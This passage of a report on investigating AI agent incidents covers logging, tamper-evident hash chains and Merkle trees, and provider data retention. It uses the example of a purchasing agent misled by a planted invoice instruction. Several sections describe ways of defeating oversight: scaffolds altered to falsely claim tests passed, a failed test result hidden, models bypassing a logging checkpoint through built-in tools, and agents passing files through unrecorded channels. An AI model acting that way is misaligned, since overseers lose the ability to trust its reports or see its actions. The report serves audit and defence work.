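- 0.1 + (100,000,000,000,000,000,000 − 100,000,000,000,000,000,000) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change the stored total. Rounding makes the answers vary only if the order of addition changes. This can happen because an AI company's server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order. Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the main cause is the constantly changing server load. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that choice.

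The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the group size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 were then the same. This slowed the system. A task that had taken 26 seconds took 42, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Engineers have since reduced the slowdown caused by making output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the original method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, with the original method, a single request that needed repeatable output on a shared server cut the total speed for 11 requests by 56%. *CoRun* (August 2026) reported a method that kept output repeatable and processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the earlier approach.

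*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could still differ depending on whether the server reused saved calculations from an earlier request, even when it handled requests one at a time. The number and type of chips can also change the answer, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

A repeatable system also doesn't guarantee the original answer. If the purchasing agent ran on an ordinary server on the day of the payment, rerunning it in repeatable mode may produce the same answer every time, but not the one the agent gave that day.

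An agent's surroundings also change. By the time investigators rerun the purchasing agent, the company may have closed the timber order. They should therefore give the agent the saved tool results and should never connect it to the bank. But if the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time, there will be no saved result to give it.

Investigators can learn more from many reruns than from one. Suppose they run the agent 100 times with the planted sentence and 100 times without it. If it pays 90 times with the sentence and 10 times without it, the sentence probably mattered. If it pays about 95 times either way, the company's rule about matching orders is a more likely cause. Neither result proves what happened in the original run, but the comparison doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

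### Which evidence disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly investigators are likely to lose them:

| Order | Evidence | What investigators depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips | Recording equipment installed before the incident |
| 2 | The full text given to the model | Software that saved it at the time |
| 3 | Tool calls and other traffic in transit | Network recording that was already running |
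| 4 | Working memory of the server that runs the agent | A copy of the memory, which is hard to interpret |
| 5 | Server logs | Whether anyone had switched logging on |
| 6 | Documents the agent can search | A copy from before people changed them |
| 7 | Saved agent transcripts and memory | Whether the scaffold kept them |
| 8 | Model weights | Whoever holds them, often the developer |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Usually the developer |

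They advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. But the furniture company learns of the forgery two weeks after the payment. By then the first four kinds of evidence will be gone unless software saved them at the time, and the company probably has no access to the last two.

The order is only a rough guide. Agent memory is seventh on the list, but container resets wiped the recent history of some of OpenAI's agents while they were still working. An agent's transcript can also disappear sooner than the server's logs if the scaffold keeps it in a temporary folder.

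The company can have its scaffold save the second and third kinds. It should immediately send a copy to a separate computer, so that a reset or a deleted folder doesn't destroy the only record.

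## How can a log show that it has been altered, and what can it not show?

The furniture company's transcript is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since the payment, and the company may have a reason to change it. If its insurer covers forged invoices only when the agent has checked the supplier's bank account, an employee might add a record of a check that never happened. Software can make such an edit easy to detect by linking each log entry to the one before it. Events that the software never recorded are a harder problem, because the links can't reveal them.

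### Three linked entries

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, followed by the text of entry n)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value because nothing comes before it. Here are three entries from the morning of the payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

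| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 2291 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Found the matching order | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Transferred €38,000 | a94b | 3f60 |

Suppose the employee changes entry 2 to "Found the matching order and checked the bank account". The hash of entry 2 is now d218, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, a94b. A program that recalculates the chain will report a break between entries 2 and 3. It would also report a break if the company removed an entry for a good reason, such as a request to erase personal data.

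However, the employee can repair the chain by putting d218 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash, which becomes 58c7. Every link then matches again. A longer chain is hardly any safer, because an ordinary computer can recalculate a million short entries in seconds. Deleting entry 3, the last in the chain, is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

Both tricks fail if the company gave the hash 3f60 to somebody else on the day of the payment, because the rewritten chain ends in 58c7 and the shortened one in a94b. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, warns that an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can produce a new, consistent chain. For the same reason, Kodathala's checkpoint for tool calls lets its operator export the latest hash and store it elsewhere.

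A lodged hash protects only the entries that came before it. If the company lodges one every midnight, a dishonest employee has until then to rewrite that day's entries.

### Who worked this out

In *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to prove when someone had written a digital document, even if the timestamping service was willing to sign a false date. One of their solutions was a hash chain, in which the service linked each document's hash to those of earlier customers, so that a false date would conflict with other people's certificates. They wanted back-dating to be infeasible even with the service's help, but Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on their scheme.

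*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way of detecting changes to earlier entries after an attacker takes over the computer that keeps the log. The logging software protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds the noon key but can't use it to work out the morning's keys. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key, so it can check the morning's entries. The attacker can still write whatever they like from noon onwards.

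In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. They wanted auditors to be able to demand proof at any time that a particular entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version the auditors saw before. A hash chain can provide both proofs, but the auditor may have to recalculate most of the chain, so Crosby and Wallach used a tree of hashes instead.

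### A tree of eight entries

This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Eight entries take four levels:

| Level | Hashes, named after the entries they cover |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Third | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Second | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

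A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. Suppose the bank has the root and wants to check that entry 3, the transfer, is in the company's log. The company sends the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The bank then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3 and combines the result with hash 4, which gives 3–4.
2. It combines 3–4 with 1–2, which gives 1–4.
3. It combines 1–4 with 5–8 and compares the result with the root.

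If they match, the entry is in the log exactly as the company sent it. This is an inclusion proof, and the bank can check it without reading the other seven entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes. Zhang built a log of this kind for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries (*Right to History*, 2026).

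The second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The company sends the hashes covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The bank combines the first two and should get the old root. It then combines 5–6 with 7–8, combines 1–4 with the result, and should get the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the company had edited entry 2 in between, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

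### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of such a log is Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue for websites. A browser relies on a certificate to check that it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to a fraudster, the fraudster can impersonate the bank. Because the logs are public, the bank can look through them for certificates it didn't request. Zhang reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

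A new certificate may not appear in a log immediately. The log's operator first returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. If the operator breaks the promise, auditors find out only afterwards, as Shaw (2026) notes in *No Decision Without a Record*.

An operator could also keep two versions of a log, showing the bank one that omits the false certificate and everyone else one that includes it. Each version would pass every check when checked alone. People can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. They can also rely on witnesses, independent organisations that sign each new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root they signed. The operator would then have to persuade enough witnesses to sign the roots of both versions.

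Certificate Transparency has an advantage over agent logs because a fraudster has to show a false certificate to a browser, and major browsers reject certificates that come without signed promises from logs. At present, an agent's bank transfer goes through with or without a log entry. A bank could refuse payment requests from agents unless they came with proof of logging, but it would have to know which requests came from agents.

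### Where to lodge the latest hash

The company can lodge its latest hash or root in several places. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared most of the options below, though not independent witnesses:

| Where the hash goes | Whom an investigator must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, but the company signs it | The company | Almost nothing |
| Timestamping service | The service | Low |
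| Public log | The log's operator | Low |
| Public log with independent witnesses | Enough of the witnesses not to collude | Low per hash, but several organisations must run servers |
| Public blockchain | The network to keep running and not rewrite its history | From a fraction of a cent to about $7 per hash |

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Its main advantage is that the two sides in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whose service to trust. The furniture company and its bank already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or public log may be the better choice in such cases.

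Storing one hash per 100 events on a blockchain would cost an operator about $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum's main network, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures are projected from measurements on a test network, using assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency. Storing a hash every ten events would cost ten times as much, but at one event per second it would cut the time an intruder has to rewrite recent entries from 100 seconds to ten.

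A lodged hash shows that a record existed by the time the hash was lodged. It doesn't show when the event happened or whether the record is true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) also warns against treating the order of hashes on a blockchain as the order of events, because fees and network delays can change the order in which hashes are recorded. If two agents each lodge hashes of their own records, the hash for the later action may appear first.

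### The design and cost of Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain. For each action, it records the tool call the model proposed, any rules the software checked, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the agent had read, the versions of its software, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because AI companies may forbid customers from logging it. Investigators would therefore lack a possible clue to whether the model noticed a planted instruction.

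The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It hashes the tree's root together with the result from the previous batch, so a missing batch also breaks a link. Only this 32-byte hash goes on the blockchain. The event contents stay in separate storage, which the operator can encrypt.

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the recorder on simulated runs of 10,000 events:

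| | Plain logging | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The recorder takes about 48 microseconds in total, which is about 27 more than plain logging, although the paper says it "adds" 48. Once every 100 events, it also prepares a blockchain transaction, which takes around 30 milliseconds but could be done in the background. A hundred thousand events would fill about 51 megabytes. None of this would noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for each answer from a model, so speed and storage are poor reasons for not keeping such a log.

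The researchers also tampered with a log at ten positions and counted how often each design exposed the change:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two events | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

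The chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its hash. Unlike the employee, the attacker in these tests evidently didn't recalculate the hashes after an edit, so the results in the middle two columns would be worse against an owner who did. The last row shows the value of storing a hash outside the log, since a second version of the log can be internally consistent.

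Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but can't show that every event reached it.

### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

A log can lose events without any dishonesty. Shaw gives the example of an agent that has permission to refund a customer $450 and does so. A moment later, the database that holds the log crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When the database restarts, the chain still passes every check because it has lost only its most recent entries. An auditor will find no record of the refund and no sign that one is missing.

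Shaw reproduced this with a service that decides whether agents may make particular tool calls. Some databases can run faster by reporting an entry as saved before writing it to disk. With this setting on, crashes in five test runs lost the entries for seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check.

The remedy is to save the record before answering. Shaw tested the service with this rule in 70 runs, using 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks. Across almost 156,000 requests, the log contained every decision that reached an agent. The rule slows the service down. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could typically get 58.5 decisions a second before delays became excessive.

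The log then had the opposite flaw, because it contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that arrived too late to use. An investigator who found "transfer allowed" in such a log couldn't assume the transfer took place.

An entry can also pass every check on the chain and still contain too little information to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that a database query ran, but not its wording or result.

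### The argument from two identical logs

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of protection for a log can make up for a missing event. The example is a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company with an attachment. Imagine two versions of March:

| | What the agent sent | What its log contains | Is the firm's statement true? |
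|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Emails A and B, both approved | A and B | Yes |
| Second version | A and B, both approved, and C, which nobody approved | A and B | No |

An auditor who has only the log sees the same entries in both cases, and so must reach the same verdict. The claim is true only in the first case, so a verdict of either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. The only safe answer is that the log can't settle the question. Signatures, hash chains and lodged hashes don't help, because they cover only the log's entries, which are identical in both cases.

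A statement such as "the agent sent no unapproved emails" is much easier to disprove than to prove. One email that definitely came from the agent and is missing from a complete list of approvals disproves it. To prove it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any other email the agent sent, such as the records of a mail server that every message must pass through.

A log can pass its checks and still disagree with another record. In one of Zhao's scenarios, the agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, while the mail server lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which happened unless the mail server also records which program sent each message.

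The proof assumes that the agent's operator may omit entries but never invents them, and that the mail server's records are accurate. An operator could also invent entries, but that would only give auditors more reason to want a second record. The second assumption matters more, because the mail server's records don't help an auditor if the operator can edit them.

Zhao recommends that buyers who hear about "tamper-proof logs" ask which record the agent does not write. In the forged invoice case, the bank keeps such a record. If the company claims that its agent made no other payments that morning, the bank's list of transfers could prove it, but the company's own log can't, however well protected it is.

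### The experiment with 28 falsified logs

Zhao supports the argument with an experiment in which a hash chain detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's log, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all of them. For the experiment, reported in *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the scaffold of Aider, a coding assistant, so that it kept a false record as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a passage the model had never written, saying that all the tests had passed.

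The chain was bound to fail because the scaffold calculated each hash from the false text. A chain built over the falsified tool records at OpenAI would have the same weakness.

Two recorders produced the outside log. One sat between the scaffold and the model and saved every request and reply. The other recorded every program the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers' software then compared this log with the scaffold's. It classed text found only in the outside log as an omission and text found only in the scaffold's log as an invention.

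The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They also ran harder tests, in which the software had to judge one unfamiliar record at a time. In the first, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. In a later test with a different model, they fixed all the rules in advance, and the software found 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms among 84 genuine records. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so the method may do worse on agents that run for days.

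People and AI models did much worse without the outside log. The AI model with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the altered records, and a panel of human readers noticed 37%.

The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in the later test. An investigator reading one of those logs would not have known that anything was missing.

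### Recording outside the agent's reach

The experiment suggests the first remedy, which is to put the recorder where the agent and its scaffold can't alter it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points that an agent must pass through to act: requests to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, changes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Before the system starts, its operator would also publish a signed list of the channels it records and the channels it knows it doesn't record. Investigators could then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never promised to record.

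The recorder works only if the agent can't bypass it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for sensitive actions and never contacted the checkpoint. An operator can search for overlapping tools and switch them off, or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the checkpoint. The strongest protection is to keep passwords and keys only on the checkpoint. The purchasing agent then couldn't pay anyone without going through the checkpoint, because it wouldn't have the bank key.

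The outside recorder can also save false information. Dai and colleagues had a scaffold change a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The recorder between the scaffold and the model saved the false result, so investigators with only that record would have believed the test had passed. The second recorder revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had saved the test program's exit code, which indicated the failure.

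### Records held by the other party

An operator that controls the outside recorder can rewrite its log too, but can't access the copy held by a company on the other side of the transaction. In their later test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the AI provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside log. The furniture company's AI provider may be able to supply its copies of the purchasing agent's model calls, if it still has them.

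*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such copies routine. In its system, Sello, the bank would sign a receipt for each request from the agent, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a public log with witnesses. An intruder who controlled the furniture company's computers could delete the agent's transcript but couldn't forge or remove the bank's receipts. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, not counting the time to send it to the log.

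The receipts contain hashes of the request and the answer, not the text, so the owner can use a receipt to check a saved copy but not to recover a lost one.

Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the system. A bank would do the extra work mainly for its customers' benefit, and might not want a permanent record of its mistakes. Large customers could demand receipts in their contracts, but the furniture company probably has too little influence to do so.

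### Numbered receipts

A set of genuine receipts may be incomplete. If a log contains 20 receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns only ten, the owner can verify all ten and still not know about the others. Sequence numbers can help reveal missing receipts. If the bank numbers its receipts for the purchasing agent and the company receives 41, 42 and 44, it knows to ask for 43. In *HANSARD*, a gap triggers an alarm as soon as the next record arrives.

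Numbering can reveal a lost record only if the number is assigned before the record can get lost. The FBI's Oklahoma City task force instead numbered records when they arrived. Numbering also can't reveal that the last record is missing, because no higher number follows it. Sending the latest number at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened, would expose this.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's own software signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipts can reveal when a model's output describes a lookup that never happened or leaves out a tool call. But as Figuera points out, they don't protect against a dishonest operator, who controls the software that signs them.

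### What collusion and hidden routes still defeat

A dishonest recorder can leave out an event without creating a gap in the numbering, by never giving it a number. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent this while one organisation controls all the records. They propose that several organisations record the same events, so that a lie by one conflicts with the others' records. If the furniture company deletes the transfer from its log, the bank still has its own record. If an accomplice at the bank deletes that too, the two logs will agree, and investigators will need a third record, such as the receiving bank's.

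Receipts from other companies can't help if the agent never contacts a company that issues them. The owner would see an empty log, which could mean that the agent did nothing or that it worked through other channels. Even a complete, numbered record of the message board at OpenAI would not have included the files that agents passed to one another through other services.

Agents on personal computers are the hardest case. Zhang's software records every action that goes through it and prevents the agent from changing the log. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can stop the software, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Running the software on trusted hardware and storing the tree's roots elsewhere would make such tampering harder. But a careful forger would take neither precaution, and could choose a scaffold that keeps no log.

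## What do these records cost in privacy and security?

The AI provider's copy of the purchasing agent's model calls could expose a false entry in the furniture company's log. But that copy also contains prices, bank details and whatever else the agent read, so the company has good reason to want it deleted soon. As a compromise, most providers keep such copies for about 30 days.

### How long providers keep conversations

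Companies usually connect their agents to a model through an API, which lets one program use another. According to OpenAI's guide for API customers, the company keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation for breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven.

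People who use the Claude app keep their conversations until they delete them. Anthropic then removes them from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

If no court order or investigation extends these periods, and the providers use them in full, an investigator could expect to find this:

| Whose conversation | After 10 days | After 45 days | After 400 days |
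|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API customer of OpenAI or Anthropic | Text | No text | No text |
| Anthropic API customer, flagged conversation | Text and scores | Text and scores | Text and scores |
| API customer with zero retention | No text | No text | No text |
| Claude app user who deleted nothing | Text | Text | Text |
| Claude app user who deleted an unflagged chat at once | Possibly text | No text | No text |

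The timber supplier asked for its money after two weeks, which leaves the furniture company about 16 days to get the provider's copy. But suppliers often give customers 30 days to pay. If this supplier had waited until then to complain, the provider would probably have deleted its copy. The longer retention period for flagged text wouldn't help, because a routine payment breaks none of Anthropic's rules.

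Customers can keep more records themselves. Some OpenAI features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Business customers can also download logs from OpenAI's compliance platform, but OpenAI keeps those for only 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to keep downloading them.

### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has handled a request. OpenAI offers this to approved customers, though it still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Account and billing records are separate from the customer's content, so investigators might still learn that the furniture company had used the model that month, but they wouldn't learn what the agent had read or written.

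In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Many banks and other regulated companies had difficulty using models on those terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for them that the company previewed in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, but the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the conversation. Anthropic then announced a similar system.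 Until it is ready, some customers can again have zero retention with the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Anthropic gives no figures for these charges.

These systems leave a victim with its own records, but they are much less useful for investigating the customer. The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so a customer with something to hide may be able to delete the only copy. If the furniture company edited its transcript, the provider would have no copy to compare it with.

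### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. The Times and several other publishers wanted the logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT, which could show how often the chatbot had reproduced their work. OpenAI was still deleting some of those conversations.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

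OpenAI argued that users own their conversations and should decide which to delete. It also said it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could not materially help the publishers, as the court recorded in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). But those few could still matter, because deleted chats may differ from the rest. For example, someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation.

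Users also objected to the order. Willison called it "very worrying", and The Decoder reports that some companies saw it as a possible breach of their contracts with OpenAI. One user asked to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but the judge refused.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep those already saved under the order. By then OpenAI and the publishers were arguing about a sample of conversations. The publishers had asked for 120 million and OpenAI had offered 20 million, but OpenAI later objected to handing over all 20 million. OpenAI (2025) told the court that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

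In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, with identifying details removed. In December, she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order also covered the data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). A district judge upheld her order on 5 January 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). In March, Judge Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

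In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had to replace about a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

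As of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet decided the main question, whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to use the articles (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI has complied with the demand for the 20 million chats, but still describes it as an invasion of privacy in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

### The case against keeping everything

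Almost none of the people in the ChatGPT sample had any part in the lawsuit. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep data on all their customers' communications for six months to two years, in case police needed it to investigate serious crime. The data included who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

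The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim but struck the directive down. The directive covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime. It didn't require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand, and it set the retention period without regard to how useful each kind of data was likely to be. The court also found its safeguards against misuse too weak.

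A law that made AI companies keep every transcript would intrude further, because transcripts contain what people wrote. A law about identifiers might be more likely to be upheld. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court allowed governments to require general retention of IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. By analogy, EU countries might be able to make AI companies keep records of which account started which run for longer than they keep the conversation itself.

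*Digital Rights Ireland* limits what lawmakers can demand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits what companies can choose to keep, allowing them to hold personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. People can also ask a company to erase their data, unless an exception applies, such as the need to keep it for a legal claim. The furniture company could rely on that exception to keep the forged invoice, but would have a much harder time using it to keep every email its agents had ever read in case somebody sued.

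The senders of those emails may not know that an agent read them. Unlike a ChatGPT user, who can delete a chat, the timber supplier can't delete its emails from the furniture company's logs.

### Logs as a target

Thieves also target stored conversations. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

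The keys made the leak worse because a thief who finds a working key in a log can take over the account. The furniture company's scaffold should therefore remove keys and passwords before it saves a transcript.

Deleting old logs limits the damage from a break-in. A thief could steal about 24 times as many conversations from a company that keeps them for two years instead of 30 days. Moving the logs to customers' own storage replaces one large target with many smaller ones, some of which customers will guard badly.

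Employees can also misuse logs. Anthropic says only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and that each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't change. These controls should deter a curious employee, but they may not stop a hacker who reaches the storage another way.

Preparing old logs for outsiders also takes work. In 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time. That is only three or four days of labour, not counting the computing, whose cost OpenAI kept confidential.

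### What victims lose when records disappear

Without records, a victim may be unable to prove a true claim. The publishers say OpenAI deleted so many conversations that they can't establish how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI has indicated that it can't restore the conversations, according to the Daily Herald. The publishers want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT frequently copied their articles, and to tell the jury about the deletions.

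A court may agree to something like this if a company destroyed evidence that it had a duty to keep. The furniture company would probably have no such remedy. If its provider deleted the conversation after 30 days, before anyone had complained, the provider would have followed its published policy.

Records can also clear someone whose key was stolen, just as login records can clear someone whose account was stolen. Once the provider has deleted its log, the furniture company's only evidence is its own statement and transcript, which its insurer may not trust.

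Most conversations will never matter to an investigation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A company can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping evidence by storing only part of each record, hiding people's names, or keeping some records longer than others.

### Ways to keep less

A provider could delete a conversation after 30 days and keep only its hash. Like the hashes in the bank's receipts, that hash would let investigators check the furniture company's copy but not recover a lost one.

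Hashes of short entries can also reveal what they are meant to hide. A payment of up to €50,000 has only five million possible values, counting every cent. A snooper who knew the rest of the entry could hash it with each possible amount in seconds and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, but the company must then keep that number with its copy of the entry.

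Deleting an entry normally breaks a hash chain. Software can avoid this by encrypting the contents of each entry and building the chain from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the contents unreadable but leaves the chain valid. Kodathala's checkpoint for tool calls instead wipes the encrypted contents of old entries and adds an entry to record the deletion. Its chain relies on hashes of the contents, so it also stays valid. Investigators could still prove that the checkpoint had allowed a payment at 09:14, but they couldn't recover the amount or the recipient.

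If the company encrypts a whole month of records with one key, it can't erase one employee's data without erasing everyone's, so it needs a separate key for each person or run. A forgotten backup of a deleted key would make the data readable again. A dishonest company could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence, though investigators would be suspicious if it did so the day after the supplier called.

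Pseudonyms hide a user's name but keep the logged text. The log might call the finance director "user 4821", and an intermediary like the one suggested for anonymous operators could release her name if a court ordered it. Investigators could still see that user 4821 had started six runs that morning. Learning who she was could take months, especially if the intermediary was in another country, and by then the intermediary might have lost her name.

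A name can also appear in the text, such as in an email signature. Removing every identifying detail can make a record useless. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations had more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs more time. They suggest a longer default for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. They accept that zero retention may make a full investigation impossible, but think strict rules on who qualifies for it could reduce some kinds of misuse.

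This approach would help most in the invoice case, because it keeps the full text of the runs most likely to cause serious losses. However, somebody has to judge the risk in advance. The purchasing agent can spend €50,000, so its logs would clearly qualify. The mail-sorting agent looks harmless, so the company might delete its logs after a month, even though the forged invoice came in through that agent. The company could prevent this by keeping the logs of every run in a chain for as long as it keeps those of the riskiest run.

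## Who must keep the evidence, and who gets to see it?

The furniture company can choose to keep its agents' logs for years, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require it to keep them at all. The Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and a 2026 amendment postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, whether investigators see the records of an AI incident depends mostly on courts, a few reporting rules and the goodwill of the company that holds those records.

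### What the AI Act requires companies to log

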